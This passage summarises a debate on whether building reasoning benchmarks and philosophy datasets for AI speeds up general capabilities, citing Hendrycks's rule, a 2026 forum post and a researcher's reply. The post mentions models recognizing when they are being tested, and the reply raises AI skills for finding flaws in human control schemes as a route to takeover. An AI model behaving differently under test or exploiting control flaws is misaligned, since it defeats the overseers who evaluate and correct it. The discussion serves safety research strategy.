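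Reasoning is on Hendrycks's 2022 list, so training models to do better on this index would probably break his rule. Early results suggest the skill is partly separate from general ability. At three companies, the model that did best on many outside benchmarks was not the one that did best on the index. But scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so ordinary progress is already improving the skill. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and the researchers estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91.

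The 2026 forum post argues against this kind of work. It argues that the same weaknesses, such as poor judgment on questions with no checkable answer, hold back both alignment research and ordinary AI research. Its best example is the instruction "let's think step by step", which seemed a harmless way to get better answers from existing models but led to the reasoning models that followed. The post also argues that a lack of skill probably isn't the obstacle, because people couldn't hand research over to an AI they didn't trust, however good it was at philosophy. It recommends direct work on alignment instead, such as stopping models from recognizing when they are being tested.

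A researcher who builds such datasets replied under the post, accepting that side effects on general capabilities exist. The researcher thought the better reason to avoid general work was that it would duplicate the efforts of companies, which already push those abilities as hard as they can. The reply compared philosophy to Ainu, a language with very few speakers. Someone could make models much better at Ainu with a good set of examples, without inventing a technique that improved anything else. Training examples for philosophy might also have little effect on other abilities, whereas a new training method would probably improve them too.

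The same reply raises a greater worry, that safety research could improve skills that would help an AI take over but are far from anything companies are trying to teach, such as finding flaws in the schemes people use to control it. A small group of safety researchers could have a large effect on those skills because nobody else is working on them. Hendrycks's rule directs attention to broad abilities, where a small group's contribution is likely to be small next to the companies' own. On this argument, researchers should look hardest at narrow, dangerous skills that a test of general ability might never measure.
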